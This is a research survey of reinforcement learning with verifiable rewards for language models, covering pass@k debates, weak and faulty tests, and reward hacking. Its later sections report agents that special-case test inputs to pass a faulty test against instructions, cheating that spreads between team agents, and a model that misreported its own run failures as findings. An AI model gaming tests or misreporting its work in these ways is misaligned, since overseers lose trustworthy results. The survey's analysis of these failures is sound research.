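*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied how best to divide a fixed number of attempts, using about 120,000 GPU-hours and mostly mathematics problems. The best number of attempts per problem grew with the total, then levelled off. With few attempts per problem, models learned quickly but stopped improving early. More attempts per problem make each update less noisy and reduce interference between problems, but allow fewer updates. On hard problems, where the base model had succeeded at most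 once in 16 attempts, more attempts per problem mainly helped the model solve problems it had been missing. This benefit also levelled off, at fewer attempts per problem than on easy problems.

The hard problems also trained better without a KL penalty, as the reweighting formula would lead us to expect.

Reusing successes takes less computation than finding new ones. When a Manufactoria problem came up again, Sun and colleagues included up to three of the model's earlier successes in the new group of attempts. The breakthrough came sooner, but the model then took longer to reach its final level, probably because the old attempts no longer matched what it would write.

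If the model has no successes to reuse, someone can supply them as demonstrations. The film-line experiment shows that this can work well. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-1.7B only from 0.48% to 14.04%, which is still poor, but training on feedback then improved it much further. Demonstrations only need to make a model good enough to produce some successes of its own. For example, raising a success rate from 0.1% to 5% raises the share of 16-attempt groups that contain a success from 1.6% to 56%.

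That experiment was unusually favourable, because the demonstrations contained the exact line that later earned the reward. Developers who want a model to solve new programming problems can only demonstrate solutions to other problems. The model then has to transfer the method to the new problems, as it did from five-branch to ten-branch networks but not from two-branch to ten-branch networks.

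## Does feedback teach new abilities or make existing ones reliable?

Training on feedback needs some successes to start from, and researchers disagree about whether it only makes those successes more frequent or also teaches new abilities. On the first view, the base model could already solve a problem now and then, and training makes it solve that problem nearly every time. On the second, training can enable a model to solve problems that it practically never solved before. If the first view is right, pretraining limits which problems the model can solve, however much feedback it gets.

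Both sides usually base their arguments on pass@k at large k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in, say, 128 or 1,024 attempts. With enough attempts, the base model should catch up to the trained model if training only makes existing solutions more frequent, but should stay behind if training adds new abilities.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on mathematics, code and problems with images. The code test used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained with pass/fail rewards on about 12,000 programming problems. It was compared with the same model before that training, which was already instruction-tuned and so not a true base model. The table gives the share of 880 LiveCodeBench problems that each version solved.

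| Attempts per problem | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% | 28.1% |
| 128 | about 50% | 42.8% |

At 128 attempts, the original model's score was still climbing steeply, while the trained model's had begun to level off. Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved in a consecutive set of about 50. Both solved 19, the original model alone solved another four, and the trained model alone solved one. The results in mathematics were similar, and they conclude that the original model limits what the trained model can do.

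The loss at large k grew as training went on. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested on those and on 821 new ones (scores in percent).

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
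| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, the first 150 steps produced most of the improvement in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Three other algorithms (PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++) left pass@256 on the new problems level with the base model's or slightly above it. So some narrowing is common, but a short run with a suitable algorithm can avoid most of it.

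Some older results on code don't fit either. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, feedback raised CodeT5's pass@1000. But CodeT5 solved barely 1% of the problems on its first attempt, so it had far more left to learn than a Qwen model that starts at 24%.

### How much a large k can prove

Given enough attempts, a base model will catch up on any problem it has some chance of solving. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would contain a solution after an astronomical number of attempts, but reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical. That is true, but the answer then depends on how many attempts are allowed. A problem a model solves once in a thousand attempts will probably count as solvable with 1,024 attempts but not with 128.

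Failures are also hard to interpret, because no finite sample can show that a model's success rate is zero. If a model fails a problem 128 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and after 1,024 failures it could still be 0.3%. So when a trained model solves a problem that the base model failed 128 times, training may have taught it something new or made a rare solution common. Similarly, a trained model that seems to have lost the ability to solve a problem may still solve it occasionally.

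Lucky guesses also inflate pass@k. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one, and a model that has understood half the problem will guess better than that. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of primary school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found sound solutions for five of six problems from the base model and four of six from the trained model. So guessing doesn't explain most of the base model's successes on these problems, though six AIME problems are a small sample.

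For code, they argue that passing every test by guesswork is nearly impossible. That is true of random programs, but a plausible program with a bug can pass weak tests, and more attempts make this more likely. If 2% of a model's programs for some problem are wrong but pass the tests, 128 attempts will include at least one of them 92% of the time. A model with more varied output probably benefits more from this, which would favour the original model when many attempts are allowed.

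Yue and colleagues also had the base model score the trained model's answers, and found that the answers had low perplexity, like those the base model tends to write itself. They take this as evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. But the check covered only two AIME problems, and perplexity is poorly suited to this check because it averages over all the tokens. If a 1,000-token solution depended on one idea that the base model would have at that point only once in 10,000 attempts, the solution's perplexity would be less than 1% higher than if the idea had been certain.

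If training only reweighted the base model's outputs, as the ideal formula describes, it would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every problem, and pass@k would rise at every k. The narrowing must therefore come from something the formula leaves out. One possible cause is that policy gradient tends to favour answers that are already common. Another is that all problems share the same parameters, so updates from easier problems can make the rare solutions to a hard problem rarer. That would explain why pass@256 fell even on the problems in the training set.

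### Which patterns training amplifies

Outsiders rarely know what is in a model's pretraining data, so they can't easily tell where a trained model's habits come from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open mathematics data. The mix included up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format: short Python programs in TinyGSM, a different style of code in OpenMathInstruct1, and prose in OpenMathInstruct2. Zhao and colleagues then trained the models on GSM8K using PPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer.

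A small model pretrained on all three collections came to write almost only TinyGSM-style programs within one pass over the problems. Most of its pass@1 improvement came at the same time. Its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model still wrote some prose solutions, pass@64 held steady, and pass@1 was about the same.

This looks like amplification, as the paper's title says. But training on feedback didn't always amplify the most common format or the most accurate one. A model pretrained on a mix with four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 initially wrote 62% of its answers in that dataset's format and 28% in TinyGSM's. Training on feedback moved it to TinyGSM's format. A model pretrained with eight copies started from similar proportions but settled on OpenMathInstruct1's format, even though its TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate, and its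 overall accuracy dropped.

The larger model's results are even harder to explain by reweighting. It ended up writing mostly prose, although after pretraining on all three collections it had written prose least often and its TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate. Under ideal reweighting, a format's final share would depend on how many right answers it supplied at the start, so prose should have ended up less common than TinyGSM-style answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to solve problems in words. If so, it must have become better at prose during training, since its prose answers were less accurate at the start.

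Training on GSM8K also helped the models solve problems they hadn't practised. One of the larger models improved from 33.4% to 43.6% on MATH-500, a harder benchmark. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@64 went up, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

### Feedback without fine-tuning first

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, blame the narrowing on the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before feedback. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints as they went. They then trained one copy of each checkpoint directly with GRPO and another with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, using GSM8K-style problems.

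Direct training on feedback raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. In the other copies, supervised fine-tuning raised pass@32 substantially, and GRPO then raised pass@1 further but lowered pass@32 slightly. Bansal and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so feedback could only refine them, whereas a model trained directly on feedback had to find its own.

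Their account fits Yue and colleagues' code result, because that model had been through instruction tuning. It doesn't fit the mathematics results, where the models trained on feedback had gone straight there from pretraining and the base models still overtook them. But Qwen's makers haven't published its pretraining data, which may well contain enough solved problems to have the same effect as fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues' pretraining mixes contained millions of solved problems, and pass@64 fell there too.

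Part of the disagreement may come from the number of attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, while many of Yue and colleagues' base models caught up only after tens or hundreds of attempts. Pass@32 results don't show whether the 1-billion-parameter base model would have caught up by 1,024 attempts.

The early results are also unreliable, because between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the random seed alone could determine whether a run improved. Bansal and colleagues report the scores of the runs that did. At 4 billion tokens, a successful run and a failed one had nearly identical rewards during training, but in the failed run pass@1 hardly improved and pass@32 got worse. The problem disappeared from 10 billion tokens on.

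### Combining two skills

The best evidence that feedback can teach something new comes from tasks where researchers know exactly what the model could do beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that change text, for example by reordering or filtering its characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B to apply each function by itself. The model wrote solutions while it could see the definitions, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed.

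In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two groups, trained the model on problems from one group and tested it on the other. Some copies of the model practised single functions and others pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). The table gives approximate accuracy on functions that the model hadn't practised in this stage.

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
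|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| GRPO on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Expert iteration on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

Practising pairs of nested functions also helped with deeper nesting that the model had never practised, raising its accuracy on four functions from 1% to 15%. It even helped with Countdown, a number puzzle, where the model reached 35% on level-three problems, provided it had already learned the game's basic skills. After training, the model rarely ignored or misread the nesting, and 55% of its remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

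Yuan and colleagues think Yue and colleagues' benchmarks hide gains of this kind, because the base model can already solve most of their problems with enough attempts. Suppose a base model can solve 80 of 100 problems within 256 attempts at each. If training makes it lose four of those and gain two of the other 20, the score falls from 80 to 78, even though the model can now solve two problems it couldn't before. The one LiveCodeBench problem that only the trained model solved could be such a gain, or it could be chance.

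Before the second stage, however, the model already solved about 5% of the three-function problems. If it had a 5% chance on each problem, 64 attempts would solve about 96% of them, and the improvement would count as amplification by Yue and colleagues' standard. Yuan and colleagues report that the base model's pass@k was near zero on the hard problems, so its early successes must have been concentrated on a few problems, although this evidence again comes from a finite number of attempts.

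The result for expert iteration is more surprising, because with pass/fail rewards its first update is the same as policy gradient's. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found and investigated a similar difference in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model on chains of symbol replacements, so they knew everything in its pretraining data and could check each of its steps. During training on feedback, the model first became better at single steps, then began to merge several steps into one. Expert iteration improved the model quickly at first, then stalled, and it produced many invalid merged steps. These may have survived because expert iteration, unlike GRPO, never penalises failed attempts.

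Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits. Afterwards, it found short, valid solutions within 16 attempts that the original model rarely produced in 1,024. Because the original model could occasionally produce such solutions, training could simply have amplified a very low success rate. That explanation is less plausible for the merged steps, which the trained model also used with new variables and on a kind of circuit that training had never required it to simplify. The model had learned a reusable method, however likely each solution had been before training.

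A model that has learned individual skills can't automatically combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, but training on single skills didn't reliably help with combined tasks. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with feedback on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but failed in almost all cases when a problem needed both. This suggests that training for code should include whole tasks, in which the output of one call determines the next, as well as single library calls.

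### When both skills are present but no solution is

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question of whether feedback creates abilities has no general answer, because it depends on where the model starts. Qu proposes measuring two things before training: how often the model produces a complete solution, and how well it performs each component skill when someone tells it which one to use. This gives three main cases:

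- *Amplification*: the model has the skills and sometimes produces complete solutions. Feedback makes them frequent, and pass@1 rises more than pass@64.
- *Composition*: the model has the skills but hardly ever combines them. Feedback can teach the combination if the model ever stumbles on it.
- *Acquisition*: the model lacks at least one of the skills, and someone usually has to supply it.

To test this, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. All three models then performed each operation almost perfectly. But none solved any of 150 problems that required two to four operations in a row, including both kinds, even with 64 attempts per problem. Qu then trained the models with GRPO, either directly or after supervised fine-tuning on 100 examples of combined operations. Scores are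 percentages, and those after feedback are averages over three runs.

| Model | Combined examples | pass@1 before feedback | pass@1 after | pass@64 before feedback | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6 | 31.1 | 7.3 | 32.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 | 47.6 | 0 | 50.0 |
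| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8 | 97.9 | 63.3 | 99.1 |

Without the examples, the two Qwen models gained nothing from feedback, although they could already perform both operations. With 100 examples, they solved a few problems, and feedback produced the rest of the improvement. With 300 examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved 89.3% of the problems within 64 attempts before any feedback. Feedback then raised its pass@1 by 24 points and its pass@64 by 11, which is closer to making an existing ability more reliable.

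Gemma could occasionally produce the combination before training, although its test results make it look like an exception because they went from no observed successes to almost half. Qu checked the training prompts and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts before training. If it solved each of those exactly once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems had a 64% chance of containing no success, so a pass@64 of zero was the likely result even for a model that could occasionally do the task.

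The same idea may settle a conflict between Yuan and colleagues and *Select and Improve* (2026). *Select and Improve* used feedback to train models on chains of three to five calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Models that had seen two-calculation chains in supervised fine-tuning improved a lot, while models that knew only the separate calculations didn't improve at all. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding that feedback can teach the combination itself.

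But these models practised on longer chains than Yuan and colleagues' model, which practised on pairs. If a model that has never combined anything gets each part of a chain right 30% of the time, it completes a chain of two 9% of the time and a chain of five only 0.24% of the time. It would therefore have plenty of successes to learn from on the shorter problems but almost none on the longer ones. If that is the reason, feedback on two-part chains should work without any examples, which would be easy to test.

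### Skills that are missing

Qu also trained versions of the three models that knew only the first operation. Feedback did not improve them, even after 100 examples of combined operations. After 300 examples, the models succeeded in 0.1% to 0.5% of attempts, and feedback raised this to between 17% and 40%.

Before feedback, these models sometimes used the second operation correctly in a sequence but still failed almost every time Qu asked for it alone. A test of separate skills can therefore miss a skill that the model has learned to use only within a sequence. Qu concedes that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the component skills predicts anything the success rate doesn't. A developer who can make only one measurement should count successes on the training prompts.

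Demonstrations can teach a model abilities it lacks. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts. Bansal and colleagues' results agree, but show that the number of demonstrations matters. With one solution per problem, supervised fine-tuning was worse than direct training on feedback at pass@1 and about equal at pass@8 and pass@32. With all of the roughly 23 solutions per problem in their data, it was better at pass@8 and pass@32, though few developers have that many good solutions to every problem. Training on feedback after fine-tuning on all the solutions gave the best pass@1 but lowered pass@32 somewhat.

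Bansal and colleagues also averaged the updates from feedback and from demonstrations at each step, instead of training on one and then the other. With one solution per problem, this gave the highest pass@32 of any method they tried, but a lower pass@1 than training on either alone. It also did not lower the model's scores on other subjects, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points.

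The missing material can also be added during pretraining. On harder problems in the style of the MATH benchmark, direct training on feedback worked less well than fine-tuning followed by feedback. To close this gap, Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model four times as large on the same data. It scored higher both before and after feedback, but its gain from feedback was no larger. They also pretrained a new model of the original size with 10 billion additional tokens, mostly mathematics, and its gain was much larger. More than a billion of those tokens were worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so the extra data may have taught the model much of what demonstrations would have taught it later.

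## What happens when the feedback rewards the wrong thing?

If developers give a model a reward of 1 when its program compiles and 0 when it doesn't, the program `print("hello world")` earns the full reward on every task. Welleck uses this example to introduce *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without doing what the developers wanted. PPOCoder, whose reward penalised programs that didn't compile, seems to have had a milder problem. In Welleck's summary, more of its programs compiled, but its other scores stayed about the same.

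Welleck's remedy is the KL penalty. Suppose that in the toy case 80% of the base model's programs compile: the 30% that are right, the 40% that forget the negatives, and 10% that do something else. Suppose also that one program in a million prints the greeting. The reweighting formula multiplies the probability of every compiling program by the same factor, so the greeting stays about as rare, however small β is. But the share of right programs rises only from 30% to 37.5%, because the faulty ones compile too. The penalty therefore protects against odd programs that the base model hardly ever writes, but it doesn't correct common mistakes that the verifier accepts.

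The penalty also limits rare tricks and equally rare solutions by the same amount. As we saw, with β = 0.2, training raises a success rate of one in a million to just 0.015%, and it would raise the rate of an equally rare trick no further. Developers who want a model to learn solutions it rarely writes have to weaken the penalty, which removes much of the protection against tricks.

### How much weak tests let through

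Tests measure correctness far better than compiling does, but they also accept some wrong programs. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. If 30% of the model's programs are correct, another 0.05 × 70% = 3.5% are wrong but pass. So 30 / 33.5, or about 90%, of the passing programs are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates.

| Programs that are right | Programs that pass | Passing programs that are right |
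|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 99% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 90% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 69% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |

Weak tests therefore do the most harm when the model rarely solves a task. On a task that it solves once in a thousand attempts, it passes the tests 5% of the time, and nearly all of the code that passes is wrong.

Training on the passing programs still helps, since passing multiplies the odds that a program is right by 1/0.05 = 20. A model that starts with 1% of its programs right can reach 17%. It then stops improving because the remaining wrong programs pass every time, so its pass rate is already 100%. If each wrong program instead had an independent 5% chance of passing at each check, a second round would multiply the odds by 20 again and bring the model to 80%.

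Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that studies of random errors have found little damage even when the verifier is wrong up to 15% of the time, but that these studies don't cover errors that recur. To measure the effect of recurring errors, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen code model on 250 MBPP tasks. Five runs used MBPP's own tests as the reward, about three per task, and five used automatically generated tests, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and there was no KL penalty.

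MBPP's own tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the models trained on the larger set finished only 0.2 points ahead (90% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.7). The wrong programs that passed MBPP's tests already appeared in samples from the untrained model, and their share didn't grow over the 400 training steps. The models apparently kept old mistakes without learning new ways to exploit the tests. MBPP's tasks are beginners' exercises, which a code model probably solves often, and the calculation predicts the least harm on such tasks. The result may not hold for harder tasks, larger models or longer training.

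Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from MBPP's tests but failed the larger set. Zhang confirmed bugs in only 47.6% of them, so failing the larger set doesn't prove that a program has a bug either.

### Tests that reject correct code

Training tasks for coding agents often come from GitHub. The agent sees an *issue*, a description of a bug or a requested feature, and earns reward by passing the tests that programmers added when they resolved it. The people who collect such tasks usually check only that the original code fails these tests and the programmers' fix passes them, so other correct fixes may fail.

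Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, looked for this problem in SWE-Gym, a collection of about 2,400 tasks. Two language models compared each condition in the tests with the issue. When a condition seemed to require something the issue didn't mention, they wrote a different fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. A reasonable fix failed the tests in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%). What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, and when two of the researchers examined 45 of the suspicious conditions, they both agreed with the models on 33.

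The task in one issue from pandas, a Python library for data analysis, was to phase out a certain kind of input and show a warning, but the issue didn't give the warning's wording. The hidden test required the exact sentence that the original programmers had written. In one GRPO group, all eight attempts added a warning, but only two reproduced the sentence and passed. Four others failed only because of the wording, so the update taught the model to guess the wording.

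A success rate of zero, which we earlier took to mean that a task was too hard for the model, can also result from these errors. In a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes for 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. In one case, adding a sentence to the issue raised the model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts.

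The tests also accepted wrong patches (proposed changes to the code). At least 26% of the distinct passing patches were wrong, and the two models did not agree that a further 37% were correct. The share of passing patches that were wrong stayed between 19% and 36%, whether one of a task's eight attempts passed or all eight did. The table of weak tests predicts a much higher share on hard tasks because it assumes that all tests are equally lenient. If one attempt in eight passes and a quarter of the passing patches are wrong, the tests accept about 3% of wrong patches. If seven in eight pass, with the same share wrong, the tests accept 64%. So some tasks may look easy because their tests are lenient.

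To test whether the errors affect training, Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with GRPO on sets of 512 tasks. In the audited sets, they had repaired or removed the tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes. The scores are pass@1 in percent, averaged over three training runs. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark of the same type as SWE-bench Verified.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
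|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong patches | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks beat training on the original ones by 2.4 and 2.7 points on the two benchmarks. Results from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when averaged over both, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original ones. The comparison set was already fairly clean, because the researchers had removed tasks with badly underspecified issues.

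Leaving out the tasks that a model never solves didn't help here, because GRPO learns almost nothing from them anyway. Filtering by pass rate in this way is common and takes much less work than an audit, but it keeps all the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves, like the pandas one. Those tasks cause the damage, and they supplied 19.5% of the groups that GRPO could learn from.

### What stronger tests cost

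The researchers built the extra tests in the last row of the table from wrong patches that had passed. For each patch, they wrote a short program on which it behaved differently from both the original code and the reference fix, then turned that program into a test. The new tests covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had passed.

Training with the stricter tests hardly changed the model. Its reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower, mostly because these tests are harder to pass. It passed them only 0.4 points more often in one run and 1.8 in another than a model trained without them would have. The unchanged benchmark scores are weaker evidence, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer wrong patches might not score any higher.

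A large set of tests can still miss bugs. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a collection of contest problems with about 100 tests each, many of them so alike that they missed the same bugs. The replacement collection has about 200 tests per problem, and they are more varied.

New tests can also introduce the error that was common in SWE-Gym. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes generated tests that caught incorrect programs but also gave correct programs inputs that the task had ruled out. Its remedy is to run new tests on solutions known to be correct and limit how many of those solutions the tests may reject.

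Stricter tests can be worth using even if they reject some correct programs. Suppose a model writes correct programs 1% of the time, and stricter tests accept only 1% of wrong programs instead of 5% but also reject a tenth of the correct ones. The share of passing programs that are correct then rises from 17% to 48%. The tradeoff is worse when the rejected correct programs have something in common, such as an unusual but valid method, because training then teaches the model to avoid that method.

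### Tests written by a model

Having a model write the tests saves a lot of work, but a model that misunderstands an issue will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes an incomplete patch that received a reward because the model-written test checked only one of the two places that needed checking.

In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used one agent to read the issue and write a test, and a second agent to repair the code. If the repair fails the test, the second agent sees the output and can try again, but it can't change the test. Before any extra training, the value of this feedback depended on where the test came from. The same Qwen model did the repairs in every row.

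| Source of the test | Solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger OpenAI model | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests | 69.4% |

The repair agent did worse with tests written by its own model than with no tests. Only 22.2% of the issues had a Qwen-written test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix. Many of the other tests would have led the agent away from a correct repair.

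Tao and colleagues then trained the repair agent with GRPO, using feedback from either generated tests or reference tests. The agent trained with generated tests solved 70.9% of SWE-bench Verified, and the agent trained with reference tests solved 72.6%. Both used the same generated tests for feedback in the final evaluation.

A difference of 1.7 points suggests that generated tests are nearly as good, but the experiment doesn't show how well they would work without the official tests. A patch earned the full reward of 1 or 1.5 only if it also passed the complete official tests. Passing the generated test alone earned 0.2, so the official tests corrected most of the errors from generated tests accepting wrong patches. Generated tests could also do harm by rejecting correct patches, because a correct patch that failed one earned only 0.1, less than a wrong patch that passed.

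The gap could also be due to chance. In the SWE-Gym experiment, scores on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points across repeated training runs on the same tasks.

A model can learn to write better tests. Tao and colleagues rewarded a test-writing agent when its test failed on the buggy code, passed on the reference fix, and distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones. This reward, together with some imitation of a stronger model, raised the share of successful tests from 22.2% to 62.2%. But every training task needs a reference fix and other patches reliably labeled as correct or incorrect, so someone must already have good tests. The agent was also trained only on Python, and its success rate was 66.7% on Rust but 2.4% on Java.

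### Gains from random rewards

If imperfect rewards still improve a model, we might conclude that the reward was good enough. Clay and colleagues tested an extreme case by giving every answer a random reward between 0 and 1. On average, such a reward shouldn't move the model in any direction. Since the reward doesn't depend on the answer, the policy gradient is

E[R · ∇ln p(y)] = E[R] · Σ ∇p(y) = 0,

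because the probabilities always sum to 1 and their changes therefore cancel out. In practice, the models changed a great deal.

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at mathematics when it trained on 100 mathematics problems. When it trained on 10,000 varied prompts from conversations, one mathematics score barely improved and another fell.
- OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, got worse in both cases. A version that had been through supervised fine-tuning fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K after 400 steps on 100 mathematics problems, while its general knowledge and instruction following stayed nearly the same. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three collapsed.

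Clay and colleagues explain this by what each model already tended to write. A model's most common answers collect the most reward by chance because it samples them most often. When a few prompts come up repeatedly, the model settles on these answers, which helps if they are usually right. But according to the formula, the effects of chance rewards should cancel on average, so something else must prevent that. Zhang cites research that traces the Qwen gains to a bias in GRPO's clipping. The comparison also varies two things at once, since the narrow sets were both less varied and a hundred times smaller.

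Whatever the cause, a gain of a few points over the starting model is weak evidence that the reward measured the right thing, especially for Qwen models trained on a narrow set of mathematics problems. A better baseline is the same model trained in the same way with a random reward, or with a different set of tests as in the two experiments with weak and strong tests. Clay and colleagues tested Qwen only on mathematics, so we don't know how easily code scores rise by accident.

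### Cheating that spreads between agents

The wrong programs in the MBPP experiment looked like honest attempts. A model can also pass tests by deliberately targeting them, for example by checking for a test's input and returning the answer the test expects. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied when AI agents do this. Each agent had a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The agent had instructions not to treat test inputs specially, and to stop and say so if it couldn't complete the task.

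When working alone, 7% of agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. When agents worked in teams and were also told that programs passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat only partly helped. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label acts as permission, but other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat was accepted, with 20% of warned agents copying an unlabelled cheat and 82% copying one marked as accepted.

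The models' weights never changed in these experiments, so training on the faulty test can't explain the spread. The spread resembles how Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples. But if developers collected the accepted programs for expert iteration, they would train the next model to cheat. Vaid leaves open whether that training would have lasting effects.

Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat accepted in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Every problem was impossible to solve honestly, so the percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

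Vaid recommends marking a program as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This catches a program that only recognises the visible inputs, because the hidden tests use different inputs. However, the agent can't use those tests to find its own bugs. During training, every reward also reveals something about the hidden tests. The agents working on the pandas issue never saw the required warning, yet GRPO rewarded the two that happened to write it. Developers therefore need a separate set of tests that never affects the reward to measure progress.

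### What tests leave out

A program can pass every test and still be insecure. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) therefore lowers the reward when Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for risky constructs such as weak cryptography, reports a serious problem. The developers have to decide how large the penalty should be. Suppose passing all tests earns 1 and each warning subtracts 0.4. A working program with three warnings then gets −0.2, which is less than the 0 for `print("hello world")`, a program that fails the tests but triggers no warnings. If each warning subtracts only 0.01, the model has little reason to avoid one.

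The greeting would lose its advantage if warnings reduced the reward only for programs that pass their tests, and never by more than the reward for passing. But the model would then learn nothing about security from tasks it fails. And a scan with no warnings shows only that the code contains none of the patterns the tool looks for.

Each term added to a reward creates another way to exploit it. PPOCoder's reward included a bonus for sharing syntax with a reference solution. Like BLEU, that bonus can be higher for a faulty program that resembles the reference than for a correct one written differently.

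Much of what people want from a model has no test suite. The research group Epoch AI has people grade models on the group's own work by the standards it sets for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met those standards, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round with slightly older models. GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An automatic check could miss this wrong conclusion because the code had run and produced results.

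In that round, models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that need judgement. This could be because training mainly improves what a verifier can check, or because the tasks that need judgement are harder. Epoch's experiments can't separate the two explanations.
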